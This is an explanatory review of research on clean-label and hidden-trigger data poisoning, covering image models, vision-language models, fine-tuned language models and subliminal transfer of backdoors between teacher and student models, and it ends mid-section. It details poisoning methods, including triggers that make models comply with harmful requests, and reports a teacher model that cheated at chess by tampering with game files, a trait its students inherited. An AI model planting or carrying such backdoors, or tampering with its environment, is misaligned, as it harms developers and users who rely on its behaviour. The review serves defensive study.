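This comparison is cleaner than the earlier ones between frozen and changing features because both kinds of fine-tuning use the same pictures and pretrained networks. On animals, training every layer weakened both attacks, and it weakened feature matching more, as the theory suggests. On faces, it made no real difference. Sunglasses and beards cover a similar part of every face, while a ball or phone can appear anywhere and at any size.

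In a separate test with every layer trained, the original hidden-trigger attack succeeded 1.1% of the time with the tennis ball and 0.1% with the phone, compared with 62.9% and 51.1% for the original Sleeper Agent. The new form of feature matching succeeded 57.5% and 30.1% of the time, so not every feature-based attack fails when all layers are trained. In their own experiments, Saha and colleagues had retrained at most three layers, and the hidden-trigger attack still worked about a third of the time.

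It is less clear how well this test represents a victim with unknown weights. Dao and colleagues call it grey-box, but they do not state whether the attacker's and victim's models started from the same pretrained weights. The two models probably did, since Dao and colleagues attribute the mismatch between them to random variation in training and different training settings, and don't mention different starting weights. If so, the attacker had the victim's starting weights but not its final ones, and most researchers on frozen features would count that as white-box access.

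Their transfer test supports the same conclusion. With gradient matching, the tennis ball and twice as many poisons, the attack scored 81.5% when the surrogate and victim were both ResNet18s. Across four very different architectures, poisons made on one and used on another never scored above 2.4%. Sleeper Agent still scored about 30% in the equivalent test with victims trained from scratch. Poisons made for a pretrained model may fit its starting weights too closely, whereas a randomly initialised victim forces the attacker to make more general poisons. This is only a guess, because the datasets and triggers also differed.

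Using all four architectures as surrogates raised the attack's success rate to between 87% and 94% on the three convolutional networks, and to 37.2% on a small vision transformer. The surrogates always included the victim's architecture, so the test does not show how well the attack works on an architecture that is not among them, although Dao and colleagues present the result as better transfer across architectures.

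These attacks were less sensitive than Sleeper Agent to the limit on pixel changes. With the tennis ball as the trigger and a tenth of the target class poisoned, gradient matching scored 64.6% with a limit of 16/255, 62.0% with 8/255 and 55.2% with 4/255. Adding poisons had a larger effect than changing the limit.

The high scores come from one random pair of classes per trigger. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), tried five pairs for each of two triggers. At its strongest setting, gradient matching made the sunglasses trigger work 97.8% to 100% of the time, but the tennis ball only 10.3% to 36.3%. The methods changed between versions, so the later scores may reflect better methods as well as a favourable pair. The earlier version also found that other objects or people could set off the backdoor by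 accident, which might give the attack away.

The later version withstood most of the 15 defences that Dao and colleagues tried. Two filters removed some of the poisons, but often also discarded many clean pictures. One method that repairs the trained model was also effective.

### Models that describe pictures

The highest success rates against supposedly unknown victims come from attacks on vision-language models, which take a picture and produce text about it. In *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker wants a model to describe the people in a triggered picture as dogs. The trigger is a faint pattern of noise over the whole picture. The attacker makes each poison by having a diffusion model, a type of image generator, repaint the most important part of a picture so that its features resemble those of a triggered picture. The poisons keep their original captions and do not contain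 the noise pattern itself.

Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights or training. They use CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, as the surrogate. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 83.8% to 87.7% of the time on image captioning across four models, and 83.6% to 85.9% of the time on questions about pictures. Five older clean-label attacks, including the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent, succeeded 7% to 15% of the time on captioning. These were designed for classifiers, so the comparison may be unfair.

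The attack lowered accuracy on ordinary questions for LLaVA-v1.5, one of the four models, from 78.2% to 74.9%. A developer with a clean model to compare against might notice the drop. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on the same model.

It is harder to say how far this result applies to fine-tuning. The paper's main text does not specify whether the victims started from released weights or were trained from scratch. They almost certainly started from released weights, since captioning and question-answering datasets are far too small to train seven-billion-parameter models from scratch. It is also unclear which parts of each model were trained. If the part that processes images stayed frozen, the attack was much easier than it would be against a model fine-tuned end to end.

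LLaVA-v1.5 processes images with a CLIP model, so the attacker's surrogate may also have been closely related to that victim's feature extractor, or even identical to it. This similarity cannot explain the whole result, because success was almost as high on Qwen-2.5-VL, whose developers trained their own image encoder. But Guo and colleagues do not compare surrogates that share weights with the victim to surrogates that do not, at least in their main experiments.

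### Gaps for fine-tuned victims

None of these experiments tests a hidden-trigger backdoor the way Zhu and colleagues tested convex polytope, with many surrogates and a fine-tuned victim whose pretrained weights are known to differ from the surrogates'. For frozen features, the benchmark poisons come closest, but the hidden-trigger attack scored only 10% there even when the attacker used the victim's own weights. For end-to-end fine-tuning, the closest is the retest by Hong and colleagues, in which Sleeper Agent scored about 35%, but they changed the pretraining data along with the weights.

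A useful experiment would be to pretrain two networks with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights, give the attacker access to only one, and fine-tune both on the same poisoned pictures. Repeating it with separate pretraining data for each network would show whether a backdoor loses as much effectiveness as the polytope attacks did. Dao and colleagues already have suitable photographs and triggers, but in their published comparisons, the architecture also differs whenever the starting weights clearly differ.

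These papers also do not test a hidden trigger on fine-tuned image classifiers using several surrogates that all differ in architecture from the victim. Using such surrogates raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from about 30% to more than 50% when the victim trained from scratch. It is unknown whether they would make an attack effective on fine-tuned victims when its success rate across architectures was at most 2.4%. The effect of longer fine-tuning is also unknown, because each of these experiments used one fixed training routine for its end-to-end victims and did not measure how far the weights had moved when the attack stopped working.

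## Language models fine-tuned on poisoned text

Developers fine-tune language models on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, much as they do image classifiers. If a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the output is a class, and "clean-label" means the same as it does for road signs. When a model answers questions or follows instructions, the label is a whole written answer, so a poisoned example is clean-label only if a person who read the request and the answer together would accept the answer.

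### What makes a written answer clean

A written answer is harder to check than a class label because it is longer and can reach the right conclusion through slanted reasoning. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought-Transfer* that poisoned examples with unchanged questions and correct final answers could pass existing filters unless the developer also discarded many clean examples.

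Changes to text are harder to hide than changes to images. Image attacks combine thousands of colour changes that are too small to notice. The smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit), and a reader can see it. To produce particular features or gradients, an attacker has to search through whole-token substitutions, and the most effective ones often make poor English. Many text attacks therefore leave the trigger visible and use an ordinary phrase that a reader would pass over.

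In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) distinguish clean-label poisoning from benign-label poisoning. In benign-label poisoning, the answer in a training example is harmless but wrong. For instance, the example might answer "Sure" to a dangerous request that the model should refuse. A filter that scans answers for harmful content would find none, but a person who also read the request would see that the answer is wrong, so the example isn't clean-label.

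### Hidden triggers in text

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that poisoned text can work without containing its trigger. In one attack, the trigger was the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", and the attacker wanted a classifier to label any review containing it as positive. People write film titles anyway, so ordinary users would set off this backdoor without knowing about it, whereas a sticker used as a trigger on a stop sign has to be put there by someone.

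Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on about 67,000 labelled sentences and sentence fragments from film reviews, plus up to 50 poisoned examples. They then tested the model on 100 negative sentences containing the trigger. They compared poisoned examples that contained the trigger with ones that shared no token with it, then repeated the comparison on two harder tasks.

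| Task | Victim | Poisons with the trigger | Poisons without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "James Bond" reviews as positive | Fine-tuned | 100% with 50 poisons | 49% with 50 poisons |
| Write negative text about the iPhone | Fine-tuned | Effect begins at about 50 poisons | Nearly 20% with 150 poisons |
| Translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" | Trained from scratch | 100% with more than 30 poisons | Over 40% with 150 poisons |

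Hiding the trigger roughly halved the attack's success rate on reviews, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The other two results are weaker than they look. An unpoisoned model might have written some of the negative sentences about the iPhone anyway. In the translation test, the poisons could contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot", so they hid only part of the trigger.

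The labels are a bigger problem, because one of the published poisons is labeled "positive" although it ends by calling something "a big fat waste of time". A checker who read it would reject the label or discard the example as nonsense. The attack on reviews therefore hides the trigger but doesn't keep the labels clean, so it is not fully equivalent to the hidden-trigger attack on images.

The attacker may also have known more than the paper suggests. Wallace and colleagues assume that the attacker does not have the victim's weights, and describe all their victims as trained from scratch with different random seeds. But the review classifier and the dialogue model both started from pretrained weights, and the attacker's surrogates probably started from the same ones. If so, the attacker lacked only the final weights, as in the fine-tuning tests of Dao and colleagues. The translation model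 did start from random weights, so its result is better evidence that a mostly hidden trigger can work in text without a shared starting point. In every test, the surrogates had the victim's architecture.

Wallace and colleagues' attack estimates the effect of taking a training step on each poison, much as MetaPoison does for images. It doesn't depend mainly on feature collision. When they plotted features from a clean model, many poisons lay farther from the triggered test sentences than ordinary examples did. Estimating the effect of training may be why the attack works when the victim fine-tunes a whole language model.

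*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence that poisons can work on a model whose starting weights differ from those of the model used to make them. The researchers used gradient matching to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training text. They made the poisons on one pretrained model, then trained another of the same architecture from different random weights. With 0.003% of the training text poisoned, a model with 360 million parameters ranked the secret responses among its 20 most likely next tokens far more often than expected by chance. A model that had never seen the poisons would have about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of matching the secret responses this well.

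The poisoning was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on it, so the target token only had to rank among the model's top 20 predictions. A particular token would rank that high by chance about 0.04% of the time, so a model can beat chance by a wide margin and still rarely produce the response, which a backdoor attacker needs it to do. The poisons were also gibberish, which a filter for readable text might remove, and the models learned from them in pretraining, not fine-tuning.

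Odd wording was of limited help in finding the poisons in the film-review data. Wallace and colleagues used a small language model to rank 6,970 training sentences by how unlikely they were as English. The most unlikely 9% contained 18 of the 50 poisons, about four times as many as a random 9% would. Genuine reviews also contain many strange sentences. A developer who already knows the trigger can look for examples whose features lie close to those of the misclassified reviews, but finding 42 of the 50 poisons this way meant reading 1,555 sentences, more than a fifth of the data.

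Stopping training early also gave some protection, because the backdoor formed more slowly than the model's ordinary accuracy improved. Wallace and colleagues describe this effect for poisons that contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know about the attack also can't tell how early to stop.

### Correct labels need more poisons

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) compared poisons with correct and false labels. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a family of small language models already trained to follow instructions, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a neutral word or phrase, visible in every poisoned review. Clean-label poisons were positive reviews with their true label, and dirty-label poisons were negative reviews relabeled "positive".

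The table shows how often the clean-label attack succeeded on the smallest model (80 million parameters) as the poisoned share of the positive reviews rose.

| Trigger word | 1% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously | 10.0% | 49.9% | 90.9% |
| Honestly | 0.3% | 6.2% | 66.4% |
| Xylophone | 2.2% | 7.2% | 81.4% |

With "honestly" as the trigger, raising the poison budget from 3% to 5% increased the attack's success rate from almost zero to two in three. Testing at only one budget could therefore make the attack look harmless or severe.

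Dirty-label attacks needed far fewer poisoned examples than clean-label attacks. With the phrase "tell me seriously" as the trigger, 17 dirty-label examples gave a success rate of 100%, while the clean-label attack used 181 to reach 99.2%. Raghuram and colleagues report that dirty-label attacks need 25 or more times fewer examples. That matches the poisoning rates in their larger datasets, 0.2% for dirty-label and 5% for clean-label, but the counts here differ by a factor of about 11.

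They give the same explanation as Turner and colleagues gave for images, that a model can fit a correctly labelled review without the trigger but needs the trigger to fit a review whose words, such as "boring", contradict its label. Distorting the natural features worked for images but is hard to do with a review, because wording that the model no longer classifies as positive may not sound positive to a human checker either.

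Because the trigger is in the data, a developer can look for it. Raghuram and colleagues score each word $w$ by

$$\log\frac{P(w\mid \text{positive})}{P(w\mid \text{negative})}$$

where each probability is the word's share of all the words in that class of reviews. They then insert the highest-scoring words into negative reviews and check how often the model changes its answer. With 5% of the positive reviews poisoned, "seriously" appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones, the highest score of any word. Inserting it changed the answer for 90.9% of the negative reviews. The runner-up, "powerful", is an ordinary word of praise and still changed 54.2%, so the developer has to look for a word that stands out on both measures.

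This defence would miss a trigger like the one in Wallace and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. Their poisoned examples never contain the trigger phrase, "James Bond", so they leave its count unchanged.

Fine-tuning the poisoned model again on clean data weakened the backdoor much more on some kinds of text than on others. After the model was trained on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews, the trigger worked on 11.1% of negative restaurant reviews, down from 85.0%. It still worked 86.4% of the time on short film reviews, the kind of text that had carried the poisons. Even after training on 100,000 clean restaurant reviews, it worked on film reviews 52.9% of the time. A developer who tests the retrained model only on the kind of text used to retrain it could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

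### Harmless answers that weaken refusals

Tan and colleagues studied benign-label poisoning in models that normally refuse dangerous requests. Each poisoned example contained a one-word trigger and an answer that only expressed agreement. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They then tested each model on new harmful requests that it had refused before fine-tuning.

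The main result is that above a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, nearly every model agreed to nearly every request that contained the trigger, regardless of the size of the model or the training set. The text after the word of agreement depended on the base model.

| Base model | Requests in the poisons | Agrees when it sees the trigger | Goes on to harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Harmful | Nearly 100% | 60% to 80% |
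| GPT-3.5 | Harmful | Nearly 100% | About 0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Harmless | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | Harmless | Nearly 100% | About 0% |

No training example contained harmful text, so the Llama models must already have been able to produce it. The poisons taught them to begin by agreeing, and they usually went on to produce the harmful text. When the poisons contained only harmless requests, the effect was weaker, and the models agreed reliably only after about 150 poisons. But the smaller Llama still produced harmful text about four times as often with the trigger as without it.

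GPT-3.5 learned the trigger just as reliably but stopped after agreeing. With 1,000 training examples, it gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger and almost none with it, so the trigger made the model safer. Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training had separated agreeing from the content that follows. That is plausible, but they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, which chose the training settings automatically, so the difference could come from those settings as well as from the base model.

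The study also used only one word of agreement and one automated judge of harm, and each Llama result is the median of only three runs on 100 requests. The attack may be easier to spot than its harmless answers suggest. Tan and colleagues point out that developers can look for many unrelated requests that all receive the same one-word answer, or for a word that keeps appearing in the same position.

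### When a fixed number of poisons is enough

The threshold of about 50 fits a broader result from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

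Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, a backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. The fine-tuning tests did not compare a range of model sizes, so the claim that size matters little rests on the pretraining runs, with some support from the two Llama models studied by Tan and colleagues.

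Developers may therefore be unable to dilute the poisons by collecting more clean data. The same kind of poison also worked on models of every size and from different random starts, so an attacker with a visible trigger needs neither the victim's weights nor a surrogate model.

These tests do not show that the result holds for hidden triggers, because every poison in them contained the trigger and openly showed the unwanted behaviour. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. A hidden-trigger poison has to work through words and features that clean examples also use, so extra clean examples could counteract it, as they may have done with the convex polytope attack on images.

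Wallace and colleagues varied the number of hidden-trigger poisons but did not report a test that kept that number fixed while adding clean data. Raghuram and colleagues also did not run such a test for clean-label poisons, so their 5% could reflect either a required share or a required count of about 180 poisons.

Souly and colleagues note that their backdoors were simple and that more complex behaviour might need more data. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that a commercial model later receives.

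### Reading the trigger from the weights

A developer who cannot find the poisoned examples may still be able to find the trigger in the finished model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that does this without running the suspect model. It requires the model's weights, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model, which do not have to come from the same task. It does not require any poisoned examples.

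The method rests on the idea that if fine-tuning taught a model to watch for one token, the early layers must have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar computes

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert, \qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and $x(k)$ is what that layer receives when the base model reads the token. The method averages $\sigma$ over several matrices in a layer. The second step compares the result with the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of the same measure among the clean models. This step is essential, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78.

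The method then selects the token with the highest $z$ in any of the early layers it scans, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. On two small models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium, that token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method selected "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before training most of these models, so the perfect score is less likely to come from tuning.

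Attackers who knew about the method could defeat it. It failed on all 16 models when the attacker trained only the later layers and disguised the untouched ones. It also failed on both triggers that Khilar tested when the attacker trained the model to suppress the signal, and the backdoor still worked every time. But someone who can only slip poisoned text into a developer's data cannot choose which layers to train or add a penalty to the training objective, so the 14 out of 14 figure is more relevant to data poisoning.

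Finding the trigger does not remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method may also fail on larger models. The main tests used models with at most about half a billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

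Khilar did not test hidden triggers. In the main tests, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, paired with wrong answers, so the early layers were repeatedly trained on its tokens. A hidden trigger's tokens never appear in the fine-tuning data, so the weights might not show the same trace. But gradient matching is designed to produce the weight change that training on the visible trigger would have caused, and a close enough match could leave a similar trace.

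## Backdoors carried by text that another model wrote

In every attack described so far, someone wrote or altered the poisons to plant a particular behaviour. Subliminal learning does not require this, and the teacher model's text need not contain the trigger or the behaviour. If the examples are lists of random-looking numbers, a human checker would accept all of them because they contain no wrong answers.

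Developers often use one language model to write training data for another, so a backdoor in the first model could spread to the second by accident. An attacker could also deliberately publish text written by a backdoored model. But Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers only models that start from the same weights. If backdoors spread only between such models, the attacker would have to guess which model the developer will fine-tune.

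### The original experiments

In the owl experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before each request, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues use the same design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest without the system prompt. To measure the effect, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways.

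According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Preferences for kangaroos and leopards did not transfer in Qwen, although Feng and colleagues later transferred the kangaroo preference with different training settings.

The effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o scored close to zero. Cloud and colleagues saw some transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those models come from the same company and may be closely related. A Qwen model differs from GPT-4o in its weights, architecture and pretraining data, so the failure is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show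 which of these differences caused it.

### Passing on a backdoor

A love of owls is always active, but a student that inherits a backdoor must also learn when to show the behaviour. In an early, informal experiment posted on an online forum, two researchers found that the behaviour transferred without its trigger. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". They collected its answers to ordinary prompts that didn't contain "mango", removed any that mentioned mangos, owls or related words, and fine-tuned copies of the original Llama on the rest.

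The students named owls more often than control students did, whether or not the prompt began with "mango". The trigger seemed to lower the rate, but other words also raised or lowered it, so this was probably noise. The teacher's backdoor may have been faulty from the start, because some of the discarded answers explicitly mentioned owls without the trigger. If the teacher already had a slight preference for owls with or without the trigger, the students may have copied only that preference.

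In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got the trigger to transfer as well. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. This teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French. Students trained on the lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a female name and 0.0% of the time when it contained a male name or none. The teachers averaged 95.5% and 0.0%, respectively.

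The 23.5% is an average over three students, each with its own teacher and data. The last two columns of the table show how strongly a female name, compared with a male one, shifts a model from English towards French. Dubiński and colleagues calculate this shift as

$$\left[\log\frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{English})}\right]_{\text{female name}}-\left[\log\frac{P(\text{French})}{P(\text{English})}\right]_{\text{male name}}$$

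where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a prepared answer in each language.

| Student | French, names the teacher trained on | French, new names | French, new question format | Student's shift | Teacher's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 10.0 | 35.3 |
| Second | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| Third | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 15.6 | 49.5 |
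| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 12.0 | 42.1 |

The backdoor worked almost as well on names the teacher had never trained on, so the students had learned something about female names in general. The success rates vary a lot, but each student acquired between a quarter and a third of its teacher's shift towards French. A model normally answers an English question in English, so it answers in French only if the shift is large enough to overcome that tendency. A student can therefore acquire part of a backdoor without ever answering in French, as some did in further tests with other training settings.

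Dubiński and colleagues also filtered the teacher's output. They removed answers that the original model would have given too, then kept the half most characteristic of the teacher. They do not report how much this filtering helped. A developer who unknowingly trained on a backdoored model's output would not filter it this way, so accidental transfer might be weaker.

Harmful behaviour without a trigger transferred more strongly. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game's files, then trained three students on lists of numbers it wrote. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

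### Training on probabilities and on sampled text

The students in the 23.5% result trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, whereas ordinary text contains only the tokens the teacher picked. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, the two kinds of training minimise

$$\underbrace{-\log p_S(y)}_{\text{sampled text}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)}_{\text{probabilities}}$$

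where $y$ is the token the teacher picked and $v$ runs over the possible tokens. On average the two are equal, but a single sampled token is a very noisy estimate of the full sum.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the original model has a 10% chance of writing a 7 at a given position in its output, and the backdoored teacher has a 10.5% chance. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities gets that 0.5-percentage-point difference from one example. If it is trained only on sampled digits, it needs about 14,400 of them before the difference is twice the standard error.

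In the main backdoor test, the students trained on probabilities for about 90,000 number lists. Dubiński and colleagues kept only the probabilities of tokens that can occur in a valid list, so the data could not directly show the teacher's preference for French words. They then trained another student on the sampled text of 4.5 million lists, without probabilities. This student answered questions with female names in French 17.0% of the time at its peak and 8.5% at the end of training, and never answered other questions in French. The first French answers appeared only after about 3.4 million examples.

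The 50-fold difference in data only roughly indicates how much the probabilities helped. The students that trained on probabilities went through their lists 16 times, about 1.4 million examples in total, so the difference in the amount of training was much smaller. The sampled-text test also used a different kind of teacher and a different way of fine-tuning the student, and it had only one student.

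Dubiński and colleagues compared training on probabilities with training on sampled text more cleanly in another experiment, where both students had the same teacher and settings. The teacher had learned an arbitrary numerical function, and the students trained on its word lists and general answers. The student trained on probabilities could predict 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, while the student trained on sampled text could predict none. The second student still learned to answer in the right format, so sampled text had passed on the simpler part of the behaviour.

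Sampled text can be enough to strengthen an ability that the student already has weakly. One student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters. The rule that links female names to French took much more text, which may be because the rule is arbitrary and the student had less to build on.

The sampled-text result is more relevant to data poisoning, because someone who posts a dataset online normally supplies only text. A developer gets the probabilities only by deliberately training on the outputs of a model that provides them. Developers do this to train smaller models from larger ones, so the stronger result applies when the larger model has a backdoor the developer doesn't know about.

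### How the student's training affects transfer

Many developers fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and add a trained correction, $\Delta W = BA$, to each chosen weight matrix. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are much smaller than the original, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits the number of independent directions in the correction.

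In the main backdoor test, Dubiński and colleagues put rank-8 adapters only on the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They acknowledge that this restriction is not standard practice. With rank-8 adapters on all layers of both teacher and student, the backdoor worked at most 1.0% of the time. With rank-1 adapters on all layers, it worked 3.5% of the time.

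Feng and colleagues repeated the French test and found that the backdoor transferred best at adapter ranks 3 to 8 and less well at rank 32 and above. It did not transfer at all with end-to-end fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate, even though the student trained this way matched the teacher's probabilities on the number lists just as well. A small adapter probably leaves the student fewer ways to reproduce the teacher's numbers without the backdoor.

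Frozen features also help the attacker in image poisoning, where they preserve the match that the attacker prepared. When a student trains on a teacher's text, frozen features help by making the student more likely to copy the teacher's hidden change along with its visible output.

End-to-end fine-tuning may still be unsafe if there is enough data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter gave cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student trained end to end did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly under both methods. This result contradicts the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, at least for preferences. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues tested the backdoor with only about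 90,000 lists, and with a single run for end-to-end fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether more data would make the backdoor transfer under end-to-end fine-tuning too.

### Must teacher and student share their weights?

Tang and colleagues tested this by changing the relationship between teacher and student in stages. Their main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and variants that differed in their initial random weights, the order in which they read the pretraining data, or both. Even variants that start with the same weights finish pretraining with different ones, so only a teacher and student made from the same finished model meet the theorem's condition.

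The teacher models preferred one animal and wrote lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues trained many student models on these lists under a range of settings, and trained controls on numbers from models without the preference. They counted a run as a success when the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The table shows how often runs succeeded and the median gain in probability when they did.

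| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo, another model family** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
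| Same initial random weights, different pretraining data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different initial random weights, same pretraining data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| **Other differences** | | |
| Different size (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal learning therefore does not require shared weights, but it is far stronger with them. In the Pythia tests with different weights and data order, 19% of runs beat every control. Chance would rarely have produced a rate above about 2%, so the effect is real. However, it is small, with a median gain of 0.8 points among the successful runs alone.

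A few runs did much better. The largest gain in that group was 61 points, compared with 99 for the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice. Training barely affected the OLMo students' language ability.

The two families also differ in what matters besides having the same model. In Pythia, sharing the initial random weights helped much more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the pretraining data helped a little more than sharing the initial weights.

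Tests on larger models gave similar results. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same one million lists of numbers, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. Before this training, the Llama model named cats in none of 1,000 answers.

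*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, pushes the model towards a trait. Adding a model's own steering vector made that model better at predicting text written by a model with the trait, even when the text was about something else. The corresponding vector in a different model helped less reliably. Adopting the trait therefore improves a student's predictions of the teacher's text more if the student represents the trait in the same way as the teacher.

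All of these results concern preferences, not backdoors. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and measured small changes in probability. A backdoor has to change the answer itself, and only when the trigger is present. Even with shared weights, the French backdoor reached at most about a third of its teacher's strength, so a much weaker version might never produce a French answer.

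Dubiński and colleagues ran the closest test of something more complex and found no transfer between models. They trained Nemotron, a model from another family, on text written by the Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. Nemotron scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task. They did not try the French backdoor on a different base model.

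### When probabilities reveal the trait

Shared weights seemed to matter much less when Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities. Each student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied the probabilities at every token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs where the teacher and student came from different base models. In 13 of the 30, that teacher passed on more of the preference than one made from the student's own base model.

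These probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names. A teacher biased toward bears can make "bear" slightly more likely at many points in a text that never mentions bears, and a student from any model family can learn from that. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated some tests using only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluding 43 animal-name tokens. When the teacher and student were the same model, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. In a similar test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred from the smaller model to the larger one.

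Although the text was clean, much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to have come from visible probabilities, which filtering only the text would miss.

The signal in number lists can also be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random sequences that had the same number frequencies but no meaningful order. In Pythia, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model, so much of the preference lay in which numbers the teacher used most. In OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so a check based on number frequencies might work for some models and fail for others.

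### Prose that works across model families

Draganov and colleagues got much stronger transfer between model families by replacing number lists with ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to answer everyday requests briefly while favouring a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, or in which another language model detected positive sentiment towards it. The remaining answers looked like training data for making a model more concise.

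The table shows how often two OpenAI models named the teacher's subject as their favourite after training on text from Google's Gemma 3. The first column for each model is a baseline in which Draganov and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data. The "informed judge" was a language model that was told the method and the subject, and "paraphrased" means another model rewrote every answer.

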